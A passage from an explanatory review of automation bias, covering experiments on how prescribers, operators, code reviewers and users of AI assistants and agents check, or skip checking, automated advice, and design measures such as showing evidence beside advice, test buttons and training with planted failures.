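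Students who prescribed the unsafe medicine experienced a lower cognitive load than those who detected it. Lyell and colleagues interpret this as a sign that students who relied on the software put less mental effort into the task, which also fits the shorter viewing times of those who made errors. The result does not fit the idea that people miss errors because a complex task overwhelms them. But the higher load among students who detected the unsafe medicine could partly be a result of detecting it, since they had to notice a conflict and decide what to do about it. Students who made commission errors did not differ in load from those who avoided them.

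The result also complicates Lyell and Coiera's suggestion that designers might reduce automation bias by lowering cognitive load. If people miss errors because they have disengaged, making the task easier will not necessarily make them check more. An easier task is more likely to help if the check itself is easier and people use the time they save to complete it.

### Harder cases

A case can be harder without the check being longer. Goddard (2012), in *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, asked 26 British general practitioners to prescribe for 20 fictional patients, some of medium difficulty and some hard. For each patient, the doctors chose a treatment, saw advice from a simulated decision aid, and could then change their answer. The advice was correct for 70% of the patients.

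The doctors changed their answer in 22.5% of cases, and their accuracy rose from 50.4% to 58%. They replaced a wrong answer with a right one in 13.1% of cases and a right answer with a wrong one in 5.2%. Only the changes from right to wrong count as automation bias in this experiment.

On the harder cases, the doctors gave fewer correct first answers (p < .0001) and were less confident. They also changed their answers somewhat more often, but the difference was not significant. Goddard gives a p-value of .06, which corresponds to a one-sided test; the usual two-sided test would give about .12. The number of changes from right to wrong did not differ significantly between medium and hard cases. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* summarises a 2014 article by Goddard and colleagues in which difficulty likewise reduced unaided accuracy but had no effect on commission errors.

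These results are weak evidence that difficulty makes no difference. A rate of 5.2% amounts to about 27 harmful changes across all 520 cases, or roughly one per doctor. Bias is also harder to detect in harder cases, because only a doctor who is right at first can change from right to wrong. Suppose the doctors initially answer 60 of 100 medium cases and 40 of 100 hard cases correctly, and bad advice leads to five harmful changes in each group. The measured rate is the same for both groups, but the doctors have abandoned one in 12 of their correct answers on the medium cases and one in eight on the hard ones.

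The experiment also did not test verification complexity. The aid offered no supporting information, so the doctors mainly had to compare its advice with their own knowledge. They changed their answers at a similar rate whether the advice was correct or not, which suggests that they often could not tell the difference. A doctor who is unsure and cannot check the advice may follow it when it is wrong without having skipped any checks.

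Heudel and colleagues, cited in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (2026), report that automation bias is especially strong when cases are ambiguous, conditions are rare, or clinicians are under time pressure. An ambiguous case differs from one that only takes a long time to check, because the available evidence may not settle whether the advice is right even if the clinician examines all of it.

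### Effects on checking and effects on errors

The prescribing data help answer whether people check complex cases less completely even without an aid, which the life-support experiment left open. Students spent a smaller share of their time on the drug reference when they had an aid, averaging 34% without alerts, 26.6% with incorrect alerts and 18.2% with correct ones. But when Lyell and colleagues modelled viewing time, they tested whether the effect of complexity depended on the type of alert and found no reason to keep that interaction in the model. The reduction in the longer scenarios therefore seems to have been about as large without alerts as with them.

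Students' use of individual pages suggests the same thing. In the longer scenarios, the share of students who opened the page for the unsafe medicine without alerts fell by 9.2 points, and the share who opened the page for a medicine with a false alert fell by 9.3. Neither fall was significant, so their similarity could be a coincidence. If it is not, people check less thoroughly whenever there is more to check, and automated advice reduces their checking further at every level of complexity. This would not explain why users of the act-on-approval aid in the life-support experiment omitted more control actions than the other groups, because that difference depended on the aid.

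The studies give less support to the claim that complexity makes people accept more wrong advice. Bailey and Scerbo found more errors on demanding displays, but those displays may simply have been harder to read. The prescribing experiments found no increase in errors. A modest drop in checking would probably cause only a small increase, because checking prevents only some errors. In the short scenarios, students who opened the page for a medicine with a false alert were about 35 percentage points less likely to make a commission error than those who did not. If that whole difference came from opening the page, a 9-point fall in the share of students who opened it would add only about 3 points to the error rate. An experiment with 120 students could easily miss an increase that small, but it could matter in a hospital where doctors see thousands of alerts.

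## Checking the output of AI assistants

A medical student who doubted an alert in the prescribing experiment could check it by opening one page of a drug reference. People who use AI assistants often have no such page and must first work out what a check should include. The assistants run on large language models, AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text to answer questions and write code. Some also work as agents, using tools to act on a computer, for example by running commands.

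### What a complete check contains

A reader checks an answer with citations entirely by reading. They open the cited source, find the relevant passage and compare it with the claim. A reviewer checks a code change by reading the diff, which shows the added and removed lines, and may also run the program. A user checks an action that an agent proposes, such as a command that deletes old files, by reading the command and looking up which files it would affect. Running the command on a copy of the files would be an intervention, much like a control action in the life-support simulation.

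In an invented example, an online shop charges some customers twice for delivery if they change their address while paying. An assistant changes 12 lines of code, adds an automated test and reports that the test passes. A reviewer could check the repair in four steps:

1. Read the changed lines.
2. Read the new test.
3. Place an order in the old version, change the address, and see the double charge.
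4. Place the same order in the new version and see a single charge.

The check has two readings and two interventions, like the most complex checks in the life-support experiment. Placing the order in the old version shows whether that order triggers the fault. This step may seem pointless because everyone knows about the fault, but if the reviewer skips it, a single charge in the new version could just mean that this order never triggered the fault. The assistant's own test could pass for the same reason. A reviewer who approves the change after reading the code and the test has completed half the check, and may have seen nothing that would expose a failed repair.

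Another reviewer might also try a foreign address, apply a discount code and run all the shop's existing tests. By that standard, someone who completes the original four steps has done four of seven, or 57%, instead of 100%. Manzey and colleagues used a task analysis to determine which steps a complete check required. Most code changes and written answers have no such analysis, so there is no agreed total number of steps to measure completeness against. Researchers usually count single actions instead, such as opening a source or commenting on a change.

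People checking an assistant's answer also have to decide which evidence is independent of the assistant. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), an experiment on how language models express uncertainty, separately logs whether people follow the model's links and whether they search the internet themselves. A linked page may be reliable, but the model chose it, so someone who reads only that page may miss a better source that contradicts it.

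### Mazes with a path to follow

Some of the clearest experiments on the effort of checking used a simulated AI instead of a language model. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five studies with 731 people, most of whom had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. The AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people achieved alone in pilot tests. For some participants, it also highlighted a path to the exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so participants could find the error by following it.

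The mazes help separate the difficulty of a task from the difficulty of checking advice about it. People can check a suggested exit by following the highlighted path if there is one, but otherwise they have to solve the maze.

In the first study, 340 people worked on easy (10 × 10 squares), medium (25 × 25) or hard (50 × 50) mazes. Vasconcelos and colleagues measured over-reliance, the share of wrong suggestions that participants accepted. When no path was shown, over-reliance was higher on medium mazes than on easy ones. Showing a path made no clear difference on easy or medium mazes but reduced over-reliance on hard ones, where it saved the most work.

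From easy to medium mazes, the estimated rise in over-reliance was about 4.0 on the statistical model's scale when there was no path and, by subtraction, about 3.2 when there was one. People therefore seem to have accepted more wrong suggestions when they had a longer path to follow, although it may also be harder to notice that a path crosses a wall in a larger maze.

The second study changed how hard each step was to follow. The AI listed its moves in words ("left, up, right") instead of highlighting the path, so participants had to trace the moves through the maze. They over-relied on the AI more with the written directions than with the highlighted path, on both medium and hard mazes. In a further analysis, the written directions were no better than a suggestion without an explanation. Comparing the written directions with the highlighted path isolates the effort per step better than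 the life-support experiment does, because the route is the same in both versions.

Two other studies tested a very easy check and a larger reward. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 participants who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion. In a separate group of 114, people over-relied on the AI less when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of 1 cent. The last study let people give up part of a 100-credit reward in return for an explanation, to measure how much they valued an easier check. They gave up about 19 credits more for a highlighted path than for written directions.

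These studies directly varied how much effort checking took, but they recorded only the participants' answers. Someone who accepted a wrong exit might have ignored the path, or followed it and missed the wall. Without a path, a participant who gave up and guessed would match the AI's wrong answer one time in four. The choice of mazes may also have exaggerated the effect of difficulty, because Vasconcelos and colleagues kept easy mazes only if all six people in a preliminary test solved them, and medium and hard ones only if at least one person failed.

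### Explanations that allow a check

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an AI's explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify the advice. An explanation of how the AI reached its answer often doesn't help with that. Their standard is complementary performance, meaning that the person and the AI together do better than either alone.

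In one example, an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence that says so in a trusted source. The reader can check the answer by reading that sentence. In another example, an AI classifies a film review as positive and highlights its praise for the special effects. The reader can see why the AI chose that answer, but has to read the whole review to find out that the critic disliked the film.

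Fok and Weld also suggest a variation on the maze. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, a highlighted path to one exit shows that it can be reached but not that it is the nearest. To check that, the person would need to see the shortest path to each exit. The operator in the oxygen example has the same problem after taking only the two readings.

If people could always tell whether the AI was right, and solved the problem themselves whenever it was wrong, their joint accuracy would be:

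joint accuracy = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *h*

Here *a* is the AI's accuracy and *h* is the person's accuracy alone. Fok and Weld give the example of a person who is right 80% of the time and an AI that is right 10% of the time. Together they reach 82%, so even a very poor AI can help if checking it is easy. If both were right 80% of the time, they would reach 96%. But if the person checked only half of the answers, chosen at random, and accepted the rest, their joint accuracy would fall to 88%.

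Fok and Weld support their argument with a table of 29 earlier results. In 24 of them, people could not use the explanation to verify the AI's answer. In 21 of these, the person and AI together did no better than the better of the two alone. In the other three they did, but they also did so when people saw only the AI's answer and confidence score. In the remaining five results, which include the mazes, people could use the explanation to verify the answer, and the person and AI together outperformed either alone.

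The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known, as Lyell and Coiera did when they rated verification complexity. Fok and Weld describe verifiability as a spectrum, so some classifications depend on judgement. Knowing that an explanation had failed to help could easily lead someone to conclude that it did not allow verification. Classifying the explanations before anyone used them would be a fairer test.

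Later research has not shown explanations to be much more useful in general. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants in total. They report that complex explanations increased cognitive load in an experiment by Cecil and colleagues, and that simplistic ones made people especially vulnerable to wrong advice in a study by Jacobs and colleagues. Naiseh and colleagues compared several explanation formats and found that none significantly improved people's ability to detect errors. Fok and Weld could argue that these explanations did not make the answers easy enough to verify, but testing that would require measuring how long the checks took.

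Most of the studies in the review measured automation bias by how often people agreed with wrong advice, so they cannot show which checks people skipped. An experiment by Kupfer and colleagues measured how thoroughly participants checked an AI's recommendations when choosing job applicants. Those who checked more thoroughly made more accurate decisions. Participants checked more when the experimenters told them that the AI could make mistakes, but not when the experimenters emphasised the participants' responsibility for the decision.

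Kupfer and colleagues also varied how the AI's dashboard presented its data. Participants checked less when the data was highly aggregated, but their decisions were no worse. Aggregation may have made it more work to reach the details behind a recommendation, which would fit the claim that people check less when checking takes more effort. It may also have given participants enough information to make some checks unnecessary.

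In the studies in the review, harder tasks didn't always make people more willing to accept an AI's advice. Zhang and colleagues found that difficult decisions increased people's workload and contributed to over-reliance. By contrast, Cao and colleagues found that people resisted an AI's suggestions more in tasks that required more logical thinking, such as spatial reasoning, even under time pressure. People may have been more confident in their own reasoning in those tasks, or found the AI's errors easier to see.

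### Opening the sources

When a language model cites sources, researchers can record part of how people check its answers. But the sources can also change how people check. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) points out, in describing an experiment on clickable links, that people may open the links and discover errors, or may treat the links as signs of credibility and accept the answer without opening them.

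People appear to open few of the references that AI assistants give. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), a study of several chat assistants, found that the rates at which users pointed at or clicked on references were below 25% on every platform. ChatGPT had the highest rates, about 22% for pointing and 12% for clicking. Users often agreed with an answer without looking at its references, including on systems whose references were less accurate.

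Users pointed at links more often than they clicked them, which the researchers interpret as a preference for quick previews over opening the source. This would fit the idea that people favour easier checks. However, users normally have to point at a link before clicking it with a mouse, so they will point at least as often as they click whatever their preferences. A preview may also tell them all they need to know. To test the effect of effort, the researchers would have to give some users the relevant passage in the preview and make others open the page to find it.

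In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), participants regarded sources as important evidence, but some admitted that clicking through to inspect them could feel like too much work. This directly supports the explanation that people check less when checking takes more effort, though people don't always know why they skip a step.

The number of citations also affects checking, but it is hard to say why. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), participants checked the citation in 24 of 96 answers that had only one, and were more likely to check at least one when there were five. It can still be true that people check less completely when there is more to check, because someone who opens one source out of five has checked a citation but completed only a fifth of the possible checks.

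More citations also give people more chances to open one. If participants had a 25% chance of checking each citation, independently of the others, 76% of them would check at least one out of five. That is about three times the share who would check a single citation, even though participants would still check only 25% of the citations on average. A fair comparison would require the number of citations each participant opened and the number they needed to open.

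In the same experiment, people who checked more citations trusted the answers less. They may have checked more because they were suspicious, or become suspicious because of what they found, and the correlation alone doesn't show which.

People's own accounts suggest that they check some difficult answers more. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a study of how users deal with false statements by language models, 38% of participants said they always verified the information and 51% said they did so selectively. One participant reported being more likely to verify an answer when a mistake would matter more, when the answer seemed illogical, or when they could not judge it from their own knowledge.

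If a reader knows nothing about a subject, looking up a source may be the only way to assess an answer, so the check is more useful. This reason for checking more is separate from the length of the check, and the same reader might still give up if the source were a 300-page report. Someone who says they verify everything may mean that they read each answer critically, which would not show up in a log of clicks.

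### Reviewing code

Companies keep detailed records of code review, so it is easier to see what people do as AI output increases. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling output with AI tools. The data cover 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before the changes become part of the program.

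By April 2026, the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, with only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The table shows how review changed over the study. The last column is a rough calculation from the changes in the shares and the 3.1-fold growth in pull requests.

| Type of review | Share of pull requests at first | Share later | Change in the number reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
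| Any human review | 89% | 68% | 2.4 times |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% | 1.7 times |
| Human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% | 3.1 times |
| Automated review by an AI | About 19% | About 84% | 14 times |

People reviewed more pull requests in total but a smaller share of them, just as the life-support operators completed more steps of complex checks but a smaller share of them. At the company, however, the main change was that each reviewer had more checks waiting. He and colleagues did not vary how hard each change was to check, although the typical pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines.

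The median reviewer's approvals without comment roughly doubled, while their written reviews stayed at about three a month. Some reviewers may have read the code carefully and found nothing to say, and this may have happened more often if the code had improved. But limited time seems a more likely explanation than better code for the steady number of written reviews, although the company had also started to rely on automated reviewers, which may have made some human comments unnecessary.

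He and colleagues also found evidence that reviewers pay more attention to AI-written code. They compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Pull requests the company labelled as AI-written were no less likely to receive a human review. They received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to complete after the first human review. Reviewers may have expected more errors in the AI-written code or found it harder to understand.

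These results are consistent with the overall decline, because a heavier workload could reduce review of all code while AI-written changes still received slightly more attention than others at any given time. But the longer delay may be partly waiting time, and adjusting for size removes one factor that makes a check longer. By the end of the study, about 90% of pull requests had the AI label, so the few without it may have been unusual.

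Studies of other projects also give conflicting impressions. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-generated and human-written pull requests within the same projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Most of the AI-generated requests received no review, and AI agents did much of the reviewing for the rest. Human-written requests were more likely to be reviewed only by people. When people helped review AI-generated requests, they often directed an agent instead of assessing the code separately.

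By contrast, Zhong and colleagues analysed 278,790 review conversations in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) and found 11.8% more rounds of human review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. Both findings could be right, because conversations exist only for code that somebody reviewed. People may ignore many AI-generated changes and examine the rest more closely. The extra rounds could also mean that the AI-generated code had more faults to correct. However, He and colleagues found no increase in rounds at their company.

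In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 software practitioners, most said they initially trusted AI-written pull requests less than human-written ones. They put particular weight on the size of the change and the expertise of the person who had instructed the AI. Despite their lower trust, they reported a similar range of verification activities for both kinds of code.

None of these code studies varied how much work a check took while keeping the code the same. A study could do this with the online shop example by giving half the reviewers a test version with the two orders already prepared and having the others set up both themselves. Researchers could log who skipped the interventions and compare the two groups to see whether the extra work made reviewers skip them. They could also plant errors in the code to see whether reviewers who skipped the interventions missed more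 of them.

### Approving an agent's actions

When an AI agent works on a long task, its user may have to check many small steps, decide whether the overall plan makes sense, or watch for signs of problems. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, describes how the company's customers supervise its agents and measures human involvement in individual tool calls, such as requests to edit a file or run a command.

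Some form of human involvement accompanied 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a single line of code, and 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler (a program that translates code into instructions for a computer). This correlation does not establish that people check less completely when the check is more complex, because the complexity of a task does not always match the difficulty of checking it. Complex tasks may also attract more experienced users, who tend to give agents more freedom.

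People may still do more supervision in total on complex tasks. If a complex task required ten times as many tool calls as a simple one, people would be involved in nearly eight times as many calls, even at the lower rate. Anthropic points out that approving each action becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Users may instead wait for the finished result and test it, which could be a better check than approving every step.

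Anthropic's own model, Claude, rated both task complexity and human involvement, and it sometimes reported involvement where there was none, so the figures for involvement are upper limits. They also include people who gave instructions without verifying anything, and exclude any review after the agent had finished.

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, showed the opposite trend, interrupting the agent more often as tasks became more complex. They may have watched more closely because they expected errors, or the agent may have made more mistakes that were easy to notice. Users supplied missing technical information or corrections in about 32% of interruptions, but 17% occurred when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, which had little to do with checking.

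New users let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to active monitoring. The higher interruption rate may also reflect harder tasks, and an interruption shows that a user was paying attention at that moment but not how much they had missed before it.

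Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the agent's requests for permission to take an action but rejected 39% of its plans. A plan is often longer than a single command, so if effort alone determined how carefully people checked, they would scrutinize plans less. But a plan also gives the user more to disagree with, and changing it early can save a lot of work. Most commands are probably harmless, so a high approval rate alone doesn't show that people failed to check them.

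Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it was measuring. Only 143, or 13.6%, refused the command. Anthropic uses this result to argue for replacing many permission requests with its own automated check, so independent replication would be especially useful.

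The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The command was equally visible both times, so longer individual checks probably don't explain the decline. Testers may have learned to approve requests automatically because earlier ones had been harmless, much as the students in the alert experiment spent less time on each alert when alerts were frequent. Testers who reached 50 requests may also have been approving them quickly from the start. If so, the lower rate partly reflects which testers were still receiving requests and overstates how much each person's checking declined.

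## Designing aids whose advice is hard to check

Anthropic took its testers' low refusal rate as a reason to replace many requests for approval with an automated check. If a person must still make the decision, designers can shorten the check, leave more of the work to the operator, let operators see the aid fail, or block an action until the operator has checked the advice. These remedies address different causes of error. A display that saves a few clicks should help operators who skip steps, but it may do little for those who open readings without taking them in.

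### Showing the evidence beside the advice

The most direct way to shorten a check is to put the readings it requires next to the recommendation. In the life-support simulation, the aid could display the valve flow and tank level under its diagnosis, so operators would not have to click for them.

Russ, Zillich and colleagues (2014), in *Applying human factors principles to alert design increases efficiency*, tested a redesign along these lines with 20 prescribers from US Department of Veterans Affairs clinics. Each prescriber treated the same three fictional patients twice, at least two weeks apart, once with the clinics' usual medication alerts and once with redesigned ones. Half saw the redesigned alerts first.

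With the usual alerts, a prescriber who saw an allergy warning had to look elsewhere in the patient's record to find the symptoms of the earlier reaction. The redesigned alerts listed those symptoms beside the warning, in a table of all the alerts for an order. For patients with poor kidney function, they also gave the risks and the medicines to avoid, neither of which was in the simulated record.

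Prescribers made a median of 2 errors with the redesigned alerts and 4 with the usual ones, out of a possible 11 (p = .024). In the one scenario that the experimenters timed, they spent a median of 56 seconds on the redesigned alerts and 85 on the usual ones. The redesign had these advantages even though the prescribers had years of practice with the old design and none with the new one.

Some of the improvement did not come from easier checking. Prescribers had to scroll to see all the text in the usual alert window, and six of them missed a total of 19 alerts because of this. The redesign removed the scroll bar and stopped showing most alerts twice. Russ and colleagues changed all these features together, so they cannot say how much each contributed. They also counted ignoring a valid alert and acting on an inappropriate one as the same kind of error, so the drop from 4 to 2 does not show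 that prescribers accepted wrong advice less often.

The redesign also caused a few new mistakes. Two prescribers who meant to go ahead with an order pressed "Cancel", perhaps because the button was at the lower right, where other programs often put "Next". Most prescribers still made at least one error with the better alerts, although the experimenters saw nobody click past an alert without examining it.

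### Turning the hardest check into one action

Displaying readings is not enough when checking for a fault also requires control actions. In the invented example of the oxygen valve, the aid diagnosed a valve stuck open, but the cause could also have been a defective sensor. The operator could tell which it was only by commanding the valve to close and then open again.

A redesigned aid could offer the whole test as one action:

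1. The aid displays its diagnosis with the flow and tank level underneath, and names the defective sensor as another fault that would produce the same readings.
2. The operator presses a "Test valve" button. The system commands the valve to close for three seconds and to open for three seconds, then returns it to automatic control.
3. A graph plots the commands and the measured flow against time.
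4. The operator chooses a repair.

If the valve is stuck, the flow stays level throughout. If it works, the flow drops after the first command and returns after the second. In the example, the flow drops and returns, so the operator rejects the diagnosis and orders a new sensor.

The aid should show the measured flow and leave the interpretation to the operator. If it displayed "Test confirms stuck valve", the operator would be trusting the aid's interpretation a second time, and a single fault in its reasoning could produce both messages. The graph is also easier to follow than separate readings that each disappear after ten seconds, because the operator can see the flow before and after each command without remembering it.

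Even with a single button, the test may take more time than it saves. In the invented figures used earlier, two control actions took 10 seconds and saved about 3 on average. A six-second test would still take longer than the time it saved if the repair had to wait for it. But if the test started as soon as the alarm came on, it could run while the operator read the diagnosis. The operator would then need perhaps 2 seconds to look at the graph, less than the test saves.

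An automatic test has to be harmless, because the system would run it before anyone had approved it. The system can't rely on the oxygen sensor to decide whether the cabin has enough oxygen for a test, because that sensor may be the defective part. The designer would need another basis for limiting the test, such as a calculation showing that closing the valve for three seconds is harmless in a cabin of that size. A programmer can usually try a command on a copy of the files, but many systems have no harmless test. A hospital, for example, can't briefly stop a patient's medicine to see what happens.

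The design could also fail over time. If users of the act-on-approval aid left out control actions because they had lost the habit of intervening, a test button would give them even less practice. They might then struggle to test a valve by hand when the button did not cover the fault. Regular practice without the button would reduce this risk but take some training time.

### Evidence that contains the aid's mistake

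An aid that selects the evidence shown to the operator can make a wrong diagnosis look well supported. Suppose a faulty flow meter leads the aid to diagnose a nitrogen leak. If the aid then displays that meter's reading, the operator sees a number that fits the diagnosis. The same thing can happen when all the sensors work. An aid that has compared only a leak and a blocked valve will display the readings that distinguish those two faults, and these may not help the operator detect a third fault that is the actual cause.

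A display of this kind can leave operators worse off even if they read it carefully. Suppose operators who open the readings themselves complete 90% of their checks and catch every error when they do, so they catch 90% of the aid's errors. If the aid instead displays the evidence, and everyone reads it but looks no further, operators will miss the errors where that evidence fits the wrong diagnosis. If those are 20% of the errors, operators catch only 80%. The display helps only if operators miss fewer errors by relying on it than they would have missed by skipping steps.

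Operators could still open other readings, but they may not think to. In the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues, only about 15% of students looked up the unsafe medicine when a false alert pointed to a different one. Drawing on earlier research, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) also warn in *Check the box!* that people concentrate on highlighted information and overlook what contradicts it.

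Designers can reduce the danger by deciding in advance which readings to show with each diagnosis, using a task analysis like the one behind the completeness score. The display would then show those readings whether or not they supported the diagnosis, and at least one should come from a sensor the aid did not use. A fixed list covers only faults the analysts foresaw, and each extra reading makes the display slower to read. Such a list is also impractical for most answers from AI assistants, because nobody knows the questions in advance. As Fok and Weld argue about explanations, the material beside such an answer is useful only if it lets the reader detect a wrong answer.

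### Leaving more of the work to the operator

Manzey and colleagues conclude that a medium degree of automation, such as the diagnosis-and-advice aid, is a reasonable compromise between the benefits and drawbacks of automated support. The act-on-approval aid was the fastest, but its users omitted the most control actions and did not improve at manual control. Manzey and colleagues also cite a planning-task experiment by Endsley and Kiris (1995), in which people took longer to make decisions after losing automated support. The slowdown was largest in the group whose members had only had to give the expert system their consent.

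The compromise causes delays while the aid is working. In the first 2012 experiment, the oxygen level spent an average of 103 seconds outside its target range with the act-on-approval aid, compared with 138 seconds with the diagnosis-and-advice aid and 143 seconds with the diagnosis-only aid. Only the difference between the act-on-approval and diagnosis-only aids was statistically significant. Where such a delay could injure someone, the act-on-approval aid might be safer overall despite the weaker checks.

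The medium degree of automation did not protect people from wrong advice either. Half the users of the diagnosis-and-advice aid followed the false diagnosis, and Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that a lower degree of automation offered no advantage here. The groups were too small to rule out an advantage. Compared with the act-on-approval aid, a rough 95% interval runs from 22 percentage points fewer errors with the medium aid to 51 points more. But the experiment gives no evidence that the medium aid prevents wrong repairs.

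The evidence for choosing the medium aid over the diagnosis-only aid is also weak. The two groups of users were about equally fast, checked the advice about equally completely and kept their manual skills. The results are mainly evidence against having the aid carry out the repair, and only for faults whose checks include control actions.

A designer could therefore have the aid carry out approved repairs only for faults that two to four readings can confirm, because users of the act-on-approval aid checked those as completely as everyone else. The operator would make the other repairs by hand and so stay in practice. This would keep most of the speed, but an operator who has got used to quick approvals might confirm a diagnosis and then wait for a repair that the aid won't make. The display would need to show clearly whether the aid or the operator should make each repair.

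Another option is to keep the act-on-approval aid but have it wait for a fixed time before every repair, which removes the reward for approving quickly. If the aid is right 99 times in 100, a ten-second wait gives the operator more time to catch the one wrong diagnosis but delays the 99 correct repairs by a total of 990 seconds.

### Practising with an aid that fails

Telling operators that an aid can fail seems to have less effect than letting them see it fail. In a 2008 study with the life-support simulation, Bahner, Hueper and Manzey tested training that included rare failures of the aid. According to Manzey and colleagues, participants who had never seen the aid fail were more inclined to accept its diagnoses without verifying them properly. Bahner and colleagues also describe a 2006 result in which people who had met false diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly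 than people who had only been warned, but did not look at the system more often while the aid reported no fault.

That last detail led to the other 2008 experiment, in which the aid failed during training by staying silent. The experimenters told all 23 participants that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. For about half of them, the aid also missed two of the ten faults in training, and the experimenters told this group afterwards how many faults they had detected themselves. In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid missed the tenth and thirteenth faults and gave a false diagnosis for the fourteenth.

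| Behaviour in the test | Only warned | Had experienced missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute before a fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Failed to notice the first fault without an alarm | 80% | 18.2% |
| Failed to notice the second fault without an alarm | 22.2% | 18.2% |
| Relevant readings opened to check a diagnosis | About 60% | About 60% |
| Followed the false diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

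The last two rows give the averages for all participants, because Bahner and colleagues found no difference between the groups. People who had experienced missed alarms watched the system more closely when no alarm was on, but they trusted the aid's diagnoses as much as before. The percentages for the first silent fault fit 8 of 10 people in one group and 2 of 11 in the other. With groups this small, the size of the effect is uncertain, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p < .01). The difference had disappeared by the second silent fault, probably because the first had given the warned group the same experience of a missed alarm.

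Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should include a failure of every function the aid performs. Even within one function, training might teach only the kind of check that trainees practised. Someone who has caught a false diagnosis by opening two readings may have learned to open readings but not to carry out control actions. If so, trainers should include at least one false diagnosis that trainees can detect only by carrying out a control action. No experiment has tested this by comparing training on easy and hard faults.

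*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* seems more pessimistic. The review concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The later results are compatible with this if "prevent" means "eliminate". In the second 2012 experiment, an early failure made people less likely to follow the final false diagnosis, but two of 44 still followed it. The experiment lasted hours, so it can't show whether the benefit would last through months of correct diagnoses.

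Failures in training also have to be much more common than in real use, or trainees would never see one. Someone who sees the aid give wrong advice on two of ten faults may expect a similar rate at work and reject good advice from an aid that is wrong once in a thousand. Trainers can explain that they raised the failure rate, though trainees may remember the failures better than the explanation.

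Kupfer and colleagues suggest repeating the experience by deliberately programming errors into working systems and pointing them out when users overlook them. In a control room, the system would have to stop any order based on a planted error before it reached the equipment. An operator who knew that some diagnoses were drills might also waste time in a real emergency wondering whether it was a drill.

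### Warnings and responsibility

The experiment by Kupfer and colleagues compared simpler measures. Its 93 participants, most of them psychology students, imagined that they were recruiters and chose five of ten applicants for each of two management jobs. A dashboard rated the applicants, but for each job it overrated two who lacked an essential qualification and underrated one whose academic title it did not recognise. The errors were not visible on the overview page, so participants had to open the applicants' individual profiles to find them.

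Everyone read basic instructions. One group also read that similar systems had made errors and that it was essential to check all relevant information. Another group read that European data protection law made them responsible for the decision and required them to verify the dashboard's ratings, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning.

For the first job, participants who had read the warning about errors visited an average of 15.2 pages of detail about the applicants' profiles, compared with 8.3 in the group with basic instructions. For the second job, they spent longer on transcripts of the applicants' chatbot conversations (32 seconds against 15) and opened more of them. Only four of the 18 comparisons between these two groups, which covered time, clicks and pages visited, showed a significant difference.

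The extra checking did not lead to better choices. Every group selected on average between 4.1 and 4.5 of the five suitable applicants, with no significant differences between groups. Kupfer and colleagues acknowledge that the task may have been too easy to show an improvement. Where people looked probably also mattered, because they could find the dashboard's errors by checking the profiles and did not need the chatbot transcripts. People who get a general warning to be careful check more, but they don't learn from it which step they are missing, and they put some of the effort into steps that cannot change the decision.

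Participants who received the warning still rated their own decisions higher, at 4.3 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.7 for those given basic instructions. A warning that makes people more confident but no more accurate could do harm if they then check less carefully, though the experiment did not test this.

Participants in the responsibility group said they felt more responsible, but they did not check more or choose better. Kupfer and colleagues note that earlier flight-simulator research found less automation bias when experimenters made people responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. They suggest that people in experiments may expect to be evaluated anyway, and that responsibility for how one reaches a decision may help more than responsibility for the outcome. The second suggestion would favour asking operators to account for the steps they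 took over reminding them that a wrong repair will be their fault. Experimenters can compare the steps taken with a list of necessary steps.

In one flight-simulator study, crews were as prone to automation bias as individuals. Adding a second person is expensive, and that person may assume the first has done the check. In the same study, people who had learned about automation bias and were encouraged to verify the system did better than people who were only prompted to verify it.

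One version of the dashboard gave each applicant a single percentage, and the other rated education, abilities and personality separately. Participants with the single percentage spent less time on the overview page (106 seconds against 181 for the first job), but they checked the rest of the dashboard just as much and chose equally well. Kupfer and colleagues recommend avoiding highly condensed scores, which seems stronger than their results support. A short summary may just take less time to read, which becomes a problem if people don't go on to check the details.

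### Steps that people cannot skip

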